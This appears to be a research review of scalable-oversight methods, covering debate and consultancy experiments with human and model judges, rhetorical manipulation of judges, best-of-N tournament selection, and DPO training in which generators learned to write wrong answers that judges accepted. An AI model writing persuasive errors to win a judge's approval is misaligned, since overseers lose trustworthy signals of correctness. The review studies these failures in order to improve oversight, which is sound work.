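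The size of the gain also depends on how well the judge does without a critic. The original prompt told the Qwen3.5-35B judge to be sceptical of the proposer and to work through an example. With a simpler prompt, its macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, and debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the original prompt and the larger Qwen3.5-122B as judge, the lead was only 3.3 points. Debate scores stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 in all three setups. With a critic, the smaller judge therefore scored about as well as the larger judge did with one, and slightly better than the larger judge did under consultancy.

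More argument didn't have the same effect as independent criticism. A second consultant, defending its own solution, made no detectable difference to the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score and lowered the Qwen3-4B judge's score by 5.6 points. Later rebuttals also changed almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only its opening, which suggests a single critique might be enough.

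### The same debates before people and models

People have different strengths from models as judges, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They analysed 507 human decisions across five conditions, using 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each person chose a statement, read a debate about it and chose again. About half started with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

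In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Those percentages imply a net gain of about 15 correct answers among about 92 people. In the consultancy condition, where people could question a single advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is good evidence that the people who read debates improved, but weaker evidence that debate is better than consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but a rough calculation suggests that a gap that size between such small groups could easily be due to chance. Two other groups read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points after reading, though neither rise was statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, and no experts verified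 them.

The gain may extend beyond the exact point under debate. When people answered a related question instead of the one they had read about, 58.4% were right, but this wasn't reliably above chance. Combining individual verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while discussion after the debate added almost nothing.

The model judges started from a very different position. These are their results when nobody had instructed them to hold a particular belief:

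| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The paper's title is a little misleading, because at least one model judge improved and most of these models were still far more accurate after a debate than the people were. The models probably knew many of the facts from training, so a debate could correct few of their answers but could mislead them on many.

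Carro and colleagues also instructed some model judges to hold a true or false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but had little effect on the others. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt included instructions both to take an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

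The paper's most worrying result came from panels in which three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold different beliefs, discussed the case after a debate. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than they switched from a wrong answer to the correct one (25.8% versus 17.7% of the time in three-judge panels, and 16.5% versus 8.6% in seven-judge panels). Wrong positions may have been more persuasive, or the judges with false beliefs may simply have stuck to them more firmly.

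The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. With seven judges, those in the minority abandoned the correct answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time. The original finding therefore applies to panels of copies of one model, and it does not show whether people in a minority would give way.

### Rhetoric with an opponent present

An opponent could protect the judge by exposing empty rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this at Brown University with 369 people and 68 debates based on four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the stories, and the debaters could interpret the facts but not invent any.

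Four of the debates were ordinary. In the other 64, one side used a style meant to exploit a bias: extra length, technical jargon, logical fallacies, or an early framing that influences how the judge reads the rest (*anchoring*). That side was right in some debates and wrong in others.

The styles shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the sides were otherwise evenly matched, the side using them would win about 59% of the time. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant, and the results do not establish whether the styles differed in effect.

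The average probably overstates the usual effect of such styles, because Liu and colleagues screened the manipulated debates before the human study. They had six model judges read each debate and rewrote it unless at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The long version also contained an extra supporting reason, so it tested more than padding.

A further limitation matters more for the debate hypothesis, because Liu and colleagues manipulated each debate by rewriting only one side's arguments, so the opponent never replied to the new fallacies or pointed out the jargon. The study shows that rhetoric can still sway people who also hear the other side, but not how well it works after a direct rebuttal.

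Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But each story always used the same order, and there were only four stories, so the difference may partly reflect which cases were easier. The two figures average about 52%, so people did little better overall than chance. No group judged the stories without a debate, so we can't tell whether the debates helped.

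Noticing the manipulation may have partly protected people from it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they answered the questions about bias after giving their verdicts, so rejecting an argument may have made them more likely to call it biased.

### How far a verdict follows the advocate

A model judge's decision can also depend on which model argues the case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured this with 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both parties, and 20 judge configurations each decided the cases after reading one argument for each side, with no rebuttals.

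Every advocate argued for both sides of every case, so an advocate should win half the time if its skill makes no difference. Suttle and Lillis define *persuadability* as the distance from that even split:

persuadability = |A's wins − B's wins| / (2 × number of cases)

If advocate A wins 75 cases out of 100, the persuadability is 50 / 200 = 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won about 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to just over 90% of the time.

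This shows that the choice of advocate can decide a case, but not that the judge was wrong, because these cases have no agreed right answer. A stronger advocate may also win by raising a better legal point. In eight comparisons, an advocate argued against a copy of itself, and only one of the two had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The one with the summary won more often in all eight. The differences were small, but they suggest that the content of the arguments affects the judge's decision.

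A low persuadability score isn't necessarily a good sign either. GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, had the lowest average persuadability. But when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its verdict in 58% of trials. It also changed its original verdict 82% of the time when it read only an argument for the opposite side. Its low score seems to reflect an inability to compare two arguments more than independence. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in only 11% of the reversed trials and 7–11% of the one-sided ones.

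### Adversaries or collaborators?

If a weak judge can't compare two arguments, it might be better for the experts to resolve the disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate, in which each model had to keep defending its initial answer, with a procedure in which two models look for the precise source of their disagreement and may change their answers. The test used expert-level multiple-choice questions on which one model had started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one.

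| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert's own answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The judges in the table, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the experts at these questions. Debate still raised their accuracy by about 30 points, mainly because it narrowed the options to two. They did no better than a coin toss at choosing between those two. On average, they did better when they read two independent arguments instead of a debate, although Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive procedures generally beat this baseline.

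Collaboration worked best on average, but the judge contributed little. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted their answer almost every time. It almost never rejected the answer when the experts agreed on a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest, so the result doesn't show that collaboration would be safe if an expert tried to mislead.

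Whether collaboration or debate worked better also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest group of judges but was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups. A better judge can make better use of a debate but can add little once the experts have agreed.

This is compatible with the finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate's lead shrank when the judge improved. They compared debate with consultancy, where a stronger judge has more opportunity to catch an error by itself. As the judge gets better, debate's lead over consultancy can shrink even while debate improves relative to the other procedure.

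### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from whether the judge already has the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues' judges needed facts from a passage they couldn't see, and Carro and colleagues' human judges were assessing unfamiliar subjects, so a debate could help both groups by giving them information. When the judge can already see all the evidence, a debater can help only by contributing reasoning the judge wouldn't have managed alone. This fits the finding that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge.

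Debate doesn't always help a judge who can't see the evidence, though. The judges in the detective debates hadn't read the stories either, and they did barely better than chance. This is probably because both accusations rested on true facts that the judge had to weigh, whereas a question about a passage can sometimes be settled by a quotation.

It also matters whether debaters choose their sides. If a critic is free to agree, its disagreement is evidence even before the judge reads its argument. With assigned sides, someone will always disagree, so the judge can learn only from what the debaters say. This may be why the critic's opening had nearly all the effect in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, and why the weak judges in Jiang and colleagues' debates did so poorly.

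Letting debaters choose their side keeps this advantage only if they choose the side they believe. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, models that knew something about the judge's character tended to choose the position the judge would like, even when it contradicted their own. Training a critic to win could strengthen that tendency.

How much debate helps a judge seems to depend more on what the judge already knows than on whether the judge is a person or a model. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, people knew little about the subjects and improved, while most of the models started with high accuracy and had little room to improve. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, neither kind of judge could see the passage, and debate raised the accuracy of both by 28 points.

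## What happens when a judge picks one answer from many samples?

A developer can have the generator answer the same question many times and let the judge pick the answer the user sees. Researchers call this *best-of-N*, where N is the number of samples. More samples raise the chance of getting at least one correct answer, but also of getting at least one convincing wrong one.

### Ways to pick a winner

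In the simplest version, the judge scores each of the N answers on its own and picks the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

In a *pairwise tournament*, the judge compares answers two at a time instead. In a knockout, the developer pairs the answers at random, the judge picks the better one in each pair, and the winners advance to a new round until one answer is left. Eight answers need three rounds and seven comparisons, and N answers need N − 1 comparisons. A knockout takes little compute, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

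In a round-robin, the judge compares every answer with every other answer and picks the one with the most wins. A wrong verdict lowers an answer's total by only one win. N answers require N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for eight answers and 2,016 for 64.

A cheaper compromise is to give each answer a few random opponents. Simply counting wins would then be unfair, because some answers draw harder opponents than others. *Bradley–Terry ranking* corrects for this by giving each answer *i* a score *s*ᵢ and assuming that

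P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.41 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 60%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. A program looks for the scores that make the judge's actual verdicts most probable, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. A small penalty on large scores prevents an answer that won all its matches from getting an infinite score.

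These scores show which answers the judge prefers, and those answers may be wrong. If the judge tends to prefer a particular wrong answer, extra comparisons only measure that preference more precisely.

### How more samples can produce a worse winner

Suppose each sample has a 50% chance of being correct, a 49% chance of being an ordinary error and a 1% chance of being a convincing error. Also suppose the judge always ranks convincing errors above correct answers, and correct answers above ordinary errors.

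The winner is correct if the pool has no convincing error and at least one correct answer. The probability of no convincing error among N samples is 0.99^N. This includes the cases where every sample is an ordinary error, which have probability 0.49^N. Subtracting them gives

P(winner is correct) = 0.99^N − 0.49^N

| Number of samples (N) | At least one correct sample | Winner correct, fixed ranking | Winner correct, knockout where the convincing error beats a correct answer 60% of the time |
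|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

Under the fixed ranking, accuracy peaks at about 0.93 with six samples. Up to that point, extra samples mainly make it more likely that at least one answer is correct. After that, they mainly make it more likely that at least one is a convincing error, which happens 92% of the time with 256 samples. A knockout, a full round-robin and direct scoring all give the same accuracy, because each picks a convincing error whenever there is one.

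If convincing errors are rarer, accuracy takes more samples to fall. If they made up one sample in 1,000 instead of one in 100, accuracy would still be about 0.94 with 64 samples and 0.77 with 256.

Real judges are rarely this consistent. The last column of the table assumes that a convincing error beats a correct answer only 60% of the time, with each match decided independently. Convincing errors and correct answers still always beat ordinary errors, and two answers of the same kind have even chances. A knockout now works well, because a convincing error has to win several matches in a row. Accuracy still falls eventually as the pool grows, but it would take about four million samples before the winner was more likely to be wrong than right.

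A convincing error can win more often in a round-robin than in a knockout. Suppose a pool of 64 has 32 correct answers, 31 ordinary errors and one convincing error. In a knockout, the convincing error must win six rounds, which it does about 7% of the time. In a round-robin, it wins an average of about 19 of its 32 matches against correct answers, while a typical correct answer wins about 16 of its 32 matches against the other correct answers and the convincing error. The convincing error still comes first only about 20% of the time, because the luckiest of the 32 correct answers often wins more than 19 of these matches.

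Luck matters less in a larger pool. With 1,024 samples, of which about ten are convincing errors, a round-robin almost always picks one of the ten, while a knockout does so about 9% of the time. A round-robin is better at finding the kind of answer the judge prefers, which helps if the judge usually prefers correct answers but hurts if it slightly prefers a particular kind of error.

### Voting on the final answer

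Voting doesn't use a judge. The developer counts how many samples reach each final answer and returns the most common one, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the reasoning is.

Voting works well against a rare convincing error. In the pool of 64 samples, the correct answer gets about 32 votes and the convincing error gets one. The correct answer wins easily as long as the ordinary errors are scattered across many answers.

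Voting fails when the wrong samples share the same answer. If all the ordinary errors come from the same misreading of the question, the correct answer gets 50% of the votes on average and the shared error gets 49%. With 64 samples, the correct answer wins only about 53% of the time, and raising this to 95% would take about 27,000 samples. On a harder question, 40% of samples might be correct and 50% might share one error. The correct answer then wins about 20% of the time with 64 samples and less than 5% of the time with 256, so extra samples make voting worse too.

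Voting and pairwise comparison can also produce different winners from the same answers. *Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with seven voters. Three rank the options A > B > C, two rank them B > C > A, and two rank them C > B > A. A has the most first choices, but B beats A by four votes to three and C by five to two.

They found a similar conflict among sampled answers to mathematics problems, using the generator's confidence in its own text instead of a judge. Voting sometimes chose a wrong answer although a correct one was available. In 70–92% of these cases, depending on the model and the problems, samples with the correct answer tended to have higher confidence than samples with a wrong answer that had at least as many votes. Comparing confidence could therefore correct many voting errors in principle, but adding these comparisons to the vote raised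 accuracy by only about two points on average, probably in part because they can also overturn correct votes.

### Four tests of selection

Four studies show how much this happens with real judges. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses chatbot replies to 5,000 prompts. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) runs knockout tournaments on mathematics, general knowledge and chess. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) ranks programs with Bradley–Terry scores. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) runs a tournament on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students.

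The table gives each study's main result, or a representative one if the study covered several tasks. The "possible gain" is the difference between picking at random and always picking the best available sample.

| Study | Pool | Judge | Result | Best available | Share of possible gain | As the pool grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landesberg | 4 replies | GPT-5, scoring each reply | Best reply picked 31.6% of the time | 100% | 21% | Not tested |
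| Guan and Du, chess moves by GPT-5.2 | 8 answers | GPT-5-mini, comparing pairs | 70% correct | 80% | 56% | Rises, up to 16 |
| Zhou and colleagues, before any rewriting | 20 programs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, comparing its own programs | 72% correct | 83% | 50% | Small simulation only |
| Samadi and colleagues | Up to 5,000 programs per subtask | A language model, comparing pairs | 447 of 600 points | Higher | Not reported | Rises, from 332 points with 50 programs |

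The shares for the two middle studies are calculated from the published accuracies. They aren't directly comparable with Landesberg's, which measures gains in quality instead of correctness, but all three judges missed much of the possible gain.

#### Scores that hide a preference

Landesberg's judge did poorly largely because it gave so many identical scores. The judge, GPT-5, could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. When replies tie for first place, one has to be picked at random. If four replies have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge scores them all the same, the expected quality of the chosen reply is about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best one.

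The usual check on a judge, how well its scores correlate with reference scores across all replies, can overstate its ability to choose between replies to the same prompt. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all replies, but only 0.27 within the replies to a single prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising that some prompts got better replies than others, which doesn't help anyone choose between replies to one prompt.

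Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the judge's scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. The judge could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't reflect. Some of the gain is misleading, though, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad reply that was easy to reject.

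The benefit also disappeared in a full round-robin between four replies. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, scoring captured 26.2% of the possible gain and the round-robin captured 12.3%. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, scoring captured 79.8% and the round-robin 68.6%. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% with scoring is so far above its 21.0% in the main test that the 40 prompts can't be typical. Still, a method that works for two replies may not work for four.

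Zhou and colleagues also compared the two ways of judging on 500 pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect. They report 86% accuracy for pairwise comparison and 59% for pointwise verdicts, but this exaggerates the difference. A pointwise judge counted as right only if it accepted the correct program and rejected the incorrect one. It accepted 96.4% of the correct programs and 37.8% of the incorrect ones, so most of its failures were ties in which it accepted both. If a coin toss settles the ties, pointwise judging picks the correct program about 79% of the time, which reduces the advantage of pairwise comparison from 27 points to about seven.

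#### A weaker judge with specific questions

Guan and Du's experiment is the closest of the four to testing a weaker judge. GPT-5-mini judged answers from GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges were also worse at the tasks than the models they judged. On the chess task, which asks for any legal square to complete a move, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 63% accuracy with voting over eight samples, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 99%.

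In each match of their knockouts, several copies of the judge compared two answers, each using a different question, such as which answer had fewer mistakes or sounder logic. The answer with more votes went through. In one example, the problem was to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, counting rotations as different. One solution fixes the 7 in a single place and gets 8, while the other allows all seven places and gets the correct answer, 56. Each solution looks tidy on its own, but the missing factor of seven is easier to notice when they are read together. Four of the five copies chose 56 and the other had no preference.

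Comparing answers in pairs helped much less without the specific questions. When the judge was asked only which solution was better, the knockout picked a correct chess move 59% of the time, barely more than the 57% for a single random sample. Repeating this general question five times per match raised the figure to 62%, compared with 70% for the specific questions.

But some of the specific questions weren't about correctness. One asked which solution was "more comprehensive and well-explained", and another asked which was more sophisticated. A convincing wrong answer could deserve to win either vote. Guan and Du didn't test whether dropping these questions would help on problems where the better-presented answer is wrong.

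In the chess experiments, judges chose the correct answer in 87.9% of matches against an incorrect one. If this rate applied independently in every round, a lone correct answer among eight would win a knockout tournament only about 68% of the time. In a full round-robin, an answer can lose a match and still win the tournament, and this format raised accuracy from 70% to nearly 76%. This is the reverse of the invented example, because these judges usually preferred correct answers and the round-robin made better use of that preference.

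Voting did worse than a single sample on this task (53% against 57%), which suggests that many of the wrong answers were the same. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, which were nearly all correct, voting reached 99% and slightly beat the knockout.

#### Programs and repeated submissions

On the 64 hardest of Zhou and colleagues' 192 programming problems, a random sample was correct 11% of the time and the top-ranked program 23% of the time. Half of these problems had at least one correct program among the 20 samples, so the judges often missed a correct program, even though they were not weaker than the generator (both were Gemini 3.1 Pro).

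Samadi and colleagues handled much larger pools by grouping the programs first. They ran every program on 100 generated test inputs and grouped those with identical outputs. They then entered one program from each group in ten matches against randomly chosen rivals and ranked the groups by number of wins. With 5,000 programs per subtask, this method scored 447 points, enough for a gold medal. Submitting random programs scored 300. Ranking groups by how well their outputs matched the majority scored only 314, because the most common behaviour is usually wrong on problems where few programs are correct.

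But the competition allows up to 50 submissions per problem, and the official grader reports whether each one works. If the top-ranked program is convincing but wrong, it uses up only one submission, and the next program can still be submitted. Choosing programs under these rules is therefore much less demanding than picking one answer for a user.

### Order and ties

A tournament needs a rule for cases where the judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers. In Guan and Du's tests, GPT-5-mini picked the first of two GPT-5.2 answers only 32–36% of the time. Guan and Du showed each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the two verdicts agreed. Otherwise, that copy of the judge voted at random.

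Zhou et al. and Samadi et al. asked the judge once, with the answers in random order. This takes half as many calls as asking once in each order, and if a verdict depends only on position, the random order makes it random too. Asking in both orders lets the developer identify those verdicts and treat them as ties.

How much a tie matters depends on the tournament. In a knockout, settling a tie at random eliminates one of the two answers, which may be the only correct one. In a Bradley–Terry ranking, each tied answer gets half a win and can still rise by winning other matches. Guan and Du let the judge declare a tie, as did Zhou and colleagues, while Samadi and colleagues required it to choose a winner.

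Swapping the order of the answers helps against a convincing error only if the judge's preference for the error depends on position. If the judge prefers the wrong answer in both orders, its preference passes the check and looks reliable.

Repeating comparisons has the same weakness, because it makes the verdict more stable but not necessarily more correct. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 repetitions on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 repetitions. In the invented example, taking the majority of 11 verdicts would raise a convincing error's chance of beating a correct answer from 60% to 75%, and its chance of winning the 64-answer knockout from about 7% to 23%.

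### Has anyone observed the decline?

None of these four studies found that a tournament's accuracy fell as the pool of fresh samples grew. On this evidence, the decline in the invented example is still only a prediction for tournaments.

The tests weren't well suited to finding it, however. Guan and Du's accuracy was higher with 16 samples than with eight for both generators on all four tasks with right and wrong answers. But 16 samples would reveal only fairly common convincing errors. If one sample in 1,000 were a convincing error, 98% of pools of 16 wouldn't contain any. Samadi and colleagues used far larger pools, but they made 50 submissions, which protected their score from a few bad choices at the top. Their score rose as the pool grew, but it fell further below the best available score, so selection missed more of what the extra samples offered.

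Zhou and colleagues simulated different pool sizes on ten hard problems, with at most 40 programs each. With a budget of 120 calls to the model, the best choice was 20 programs with ten comparisons each. A larger pool left too few comparisons per program, which is a different problem from convincing errors misleading the judge. With a larger budget, the best pool size increased.

Average accuracy can also hide a decline on some questions. If the judge prefers a wrong answer on one question in ten, extra samples could lower accuracy on those questions while raising it on the rest. In Guan and Du's test with 16 samples on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5.2 produced at least one correct answer to 28% of the questions, but the tournament chose a correct answer to only 15%. Tracking accuracy on each question as N increased would show whether larger pools caused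 any of those failures, and whether a developer should limit N.

Theory doesn't rule out a decline either. Guan and Du cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that a knockout tournament's chance of failure can shrink towards zero if the generator is sometimes right and the judge does better than chance. A judge that prefers a convincing error to a correct answer 60% of the time doesn't meet the second condition for that pair.

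Repeated selection produced the closest thing to a decline in these studies. On 82 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, Zhou and colleagues had the model rewrite its higher-ranked answers using the judge's criticisms, then ranked them again. After two rounds, the accuracy of the top-ranked answer had fallen from 58.5% to 54.3%, while the accuracy of voting had risen by 3.1 points. The fall amounts to only three or four questions, so it could be chance, and the pool of answers didn't grow. But rewriting answers to suit a judge is more like training than drawing new samples is, and researchers have also used best-of-N selection to reproduce judge hacking, which normally results from training.

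## What does a generator learn when a judge's verdict is its reward?

Best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged, so each new question gets the same mixture of correct answers and errors, but training changes that mixture. The generator writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats with answers from the altered generator, often hundreds of times.

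If the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, the generator can increase its reward by getting more questions right. It can also increase its reward by writing wrong answers that the judge is more likely to accept. On a question that the generator can't solve, only the second method is available.

### More approval, same accuracy

Zhou tested this with *self-play*, in which one model both writes the answers and judges them. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K arithmetic questions and then judged each answer without seeing the correct one. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one accepted and one rejected, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A separate program checked the final answers to 1,319 test questions against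 gold labels, which were not used in training.

Before training, the judge accepted 71.6% of the answers and 20.9% were correct. After training, it accepted 93.8% and 20.2% were correct, averaged over three runs. In longer runs of five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy didn't clearly change.

When a model judges its own work, training also changes the judge, so it might simply have become more lenient. Zhou checked this by having a copy of the model from before training judge the answers. On a sample of 128 test questions, the copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers from the untrained generator and 89% of those from the trained one, so the answers had become more convincing. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than before, so padding doesn't explain the increase.

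### How large the gap can get

Zhou's equation for the judge–truth gap shows where the extra approval came from. The judge accepts some of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones. Subtracting all the correct answers from that total leaves the wrong answers that it accepts minus the correct answers that it rejects. If a share *a* of the answers is correct,

gap = (1 − *a*) × false-positive rate − *a* × false-negative rate

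where the *false-negative rate* is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Before training, the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.51. In one of the three runs, the false-positive rate then rose to 0.906 while the false-negative rate stayed at about 0.035. The gap in that run was therefore about 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035 = 0.72, slightly below the three-run average of 0.735. The judge had accepted about 96% of correct answers from the start, so nearly all the new approval went to wrong ones. Its discrimination fell from 31 points to 6.

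The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, which makes the false-positive rate 1, the false-negative rate 0, and the gap 1 − *a*. A generator that is right 84% of the time therefore can't have a gap of more than 16 points, however badly the judge performs.

| Generator and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
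|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, step-by-step reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

The ceiling follows from the fact that a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, though Zhou presents it as a falsifiable prediction. The informative result is that, with reasoning suppressed, training took the gap to more than nine tenths of the ceiling. On TruthfulQA the gap was negative, which means the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

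The third row also shows why a small gap can be misleading. The judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but its acceptance rate was only 8.6 points too high because there were few wrong answers to accept.

Zhou deliberately lowered the accuracy in the first two rows, without changing the task, by turning off the models' reasoning mode and making them return a short structured answer. When Qwen3-4B had space to work through the same problems, it got 93% right. The judge in the headline result was the same model as the generator, so it was not weaker. It rejected almost every wrong answer when Zhou made it commit to its own answer first.

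Accuracy can also be low without suppression. On recent programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B wrote correct programs only 30% of the time with its normal reasoning. Its acceptance rate as a judge was 27.5 points too high before any training or selection.

Zhou suggests that developers could predict the danger before training by multiplying the share of wrong answers by the judge's false-positive rate. This product separates the high-accuracy settings from the low-accuracy ones, but it works less well among similar models. Of the four Qwen sizes Zhou trained, the 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest product (0.30) but the second-largest gap after training (0.62). It started as the strictest judge of the four, accepting 44% of wrong answers, but training raised that to 93%, so a low initial false-positive rate is weak protection.

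### Is the judge's verdict to blame?

To test whether the training method caused the problem regardless of the reward, Zhou kept the data and the method but rewarded answers that matched the gold label. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap hardly changed. In the matching runs with the judge's verdict as the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat.

In a similar check by Wang, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator gained 5.4 points of accuracy when trained on true labels but showed no gain when trained on a judge's verdicts. A generator a third that size showed no clear gain from either, so flat accuracy doesn't always mean the judge is the cause.

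Whether acceptance rises also depends on chance. Zhou ran Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge five times, changing only the random seed. Three runs showed the same pattern as Qwen, with acceptance rising from about 65% to between 81% and 86% while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, acceptance didn't rise. Gemma's answers also became longer in the three affected runs, whereas the errors that Qwen accepted had become shorter.

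### Errors that fool other judges

Zhou showed the Qwen3-4B answers to four other models that had no part in the training. This tests whether a second judge would catch these errors. The rates below are for one run, and the middle column is calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Correct answers accepted, before → after training | Discrimination, in points |
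|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator itself) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% | 31.3 → 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% | 36.0 → 10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% | 37.7 → 16.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% | 20.7 → 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% | 27.0 → 8.2 |

Every judge became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, including four the generator had never trained against. Even the judge with 3.5 times as many parameters accepted three quarters of the wrong answers. The errors therefore exploited something these models have in common. Requiring judges from three families to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers.

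Llama is a partial exception. Its acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 9 points, and more than half of its lost discrimination came from rejecting correct answers more often, so "more convincing" describes only part of the change. Because all five judges are fairly small, these results can't show whether the errors would fool a much stronger judge.

### The same gap without training

Zhou also used best-of-N selection as a substitute for training that takes less compute. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then picked the one it rated highest. Its acceptance rate exceeded the share of programs that passed the tests by 20 percentage points with one program per problem and by 59 points with 16. The share of chosen programs that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

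Part of that growth would occur even if the judge had no preference for convincing errors, since a judge that tossed a coin for each program would almost always accept at least one of 16. The two-point rise in correct programs is more informative, because it means the judge's choices were barely better than random. A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, still had a gap of 38 points with 16 programs.

The wording of the judge's instructions made a large difference for some models. On the same selected programs, Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate was 11 points too low under strict instructions and 72 points too high under lenient ones.

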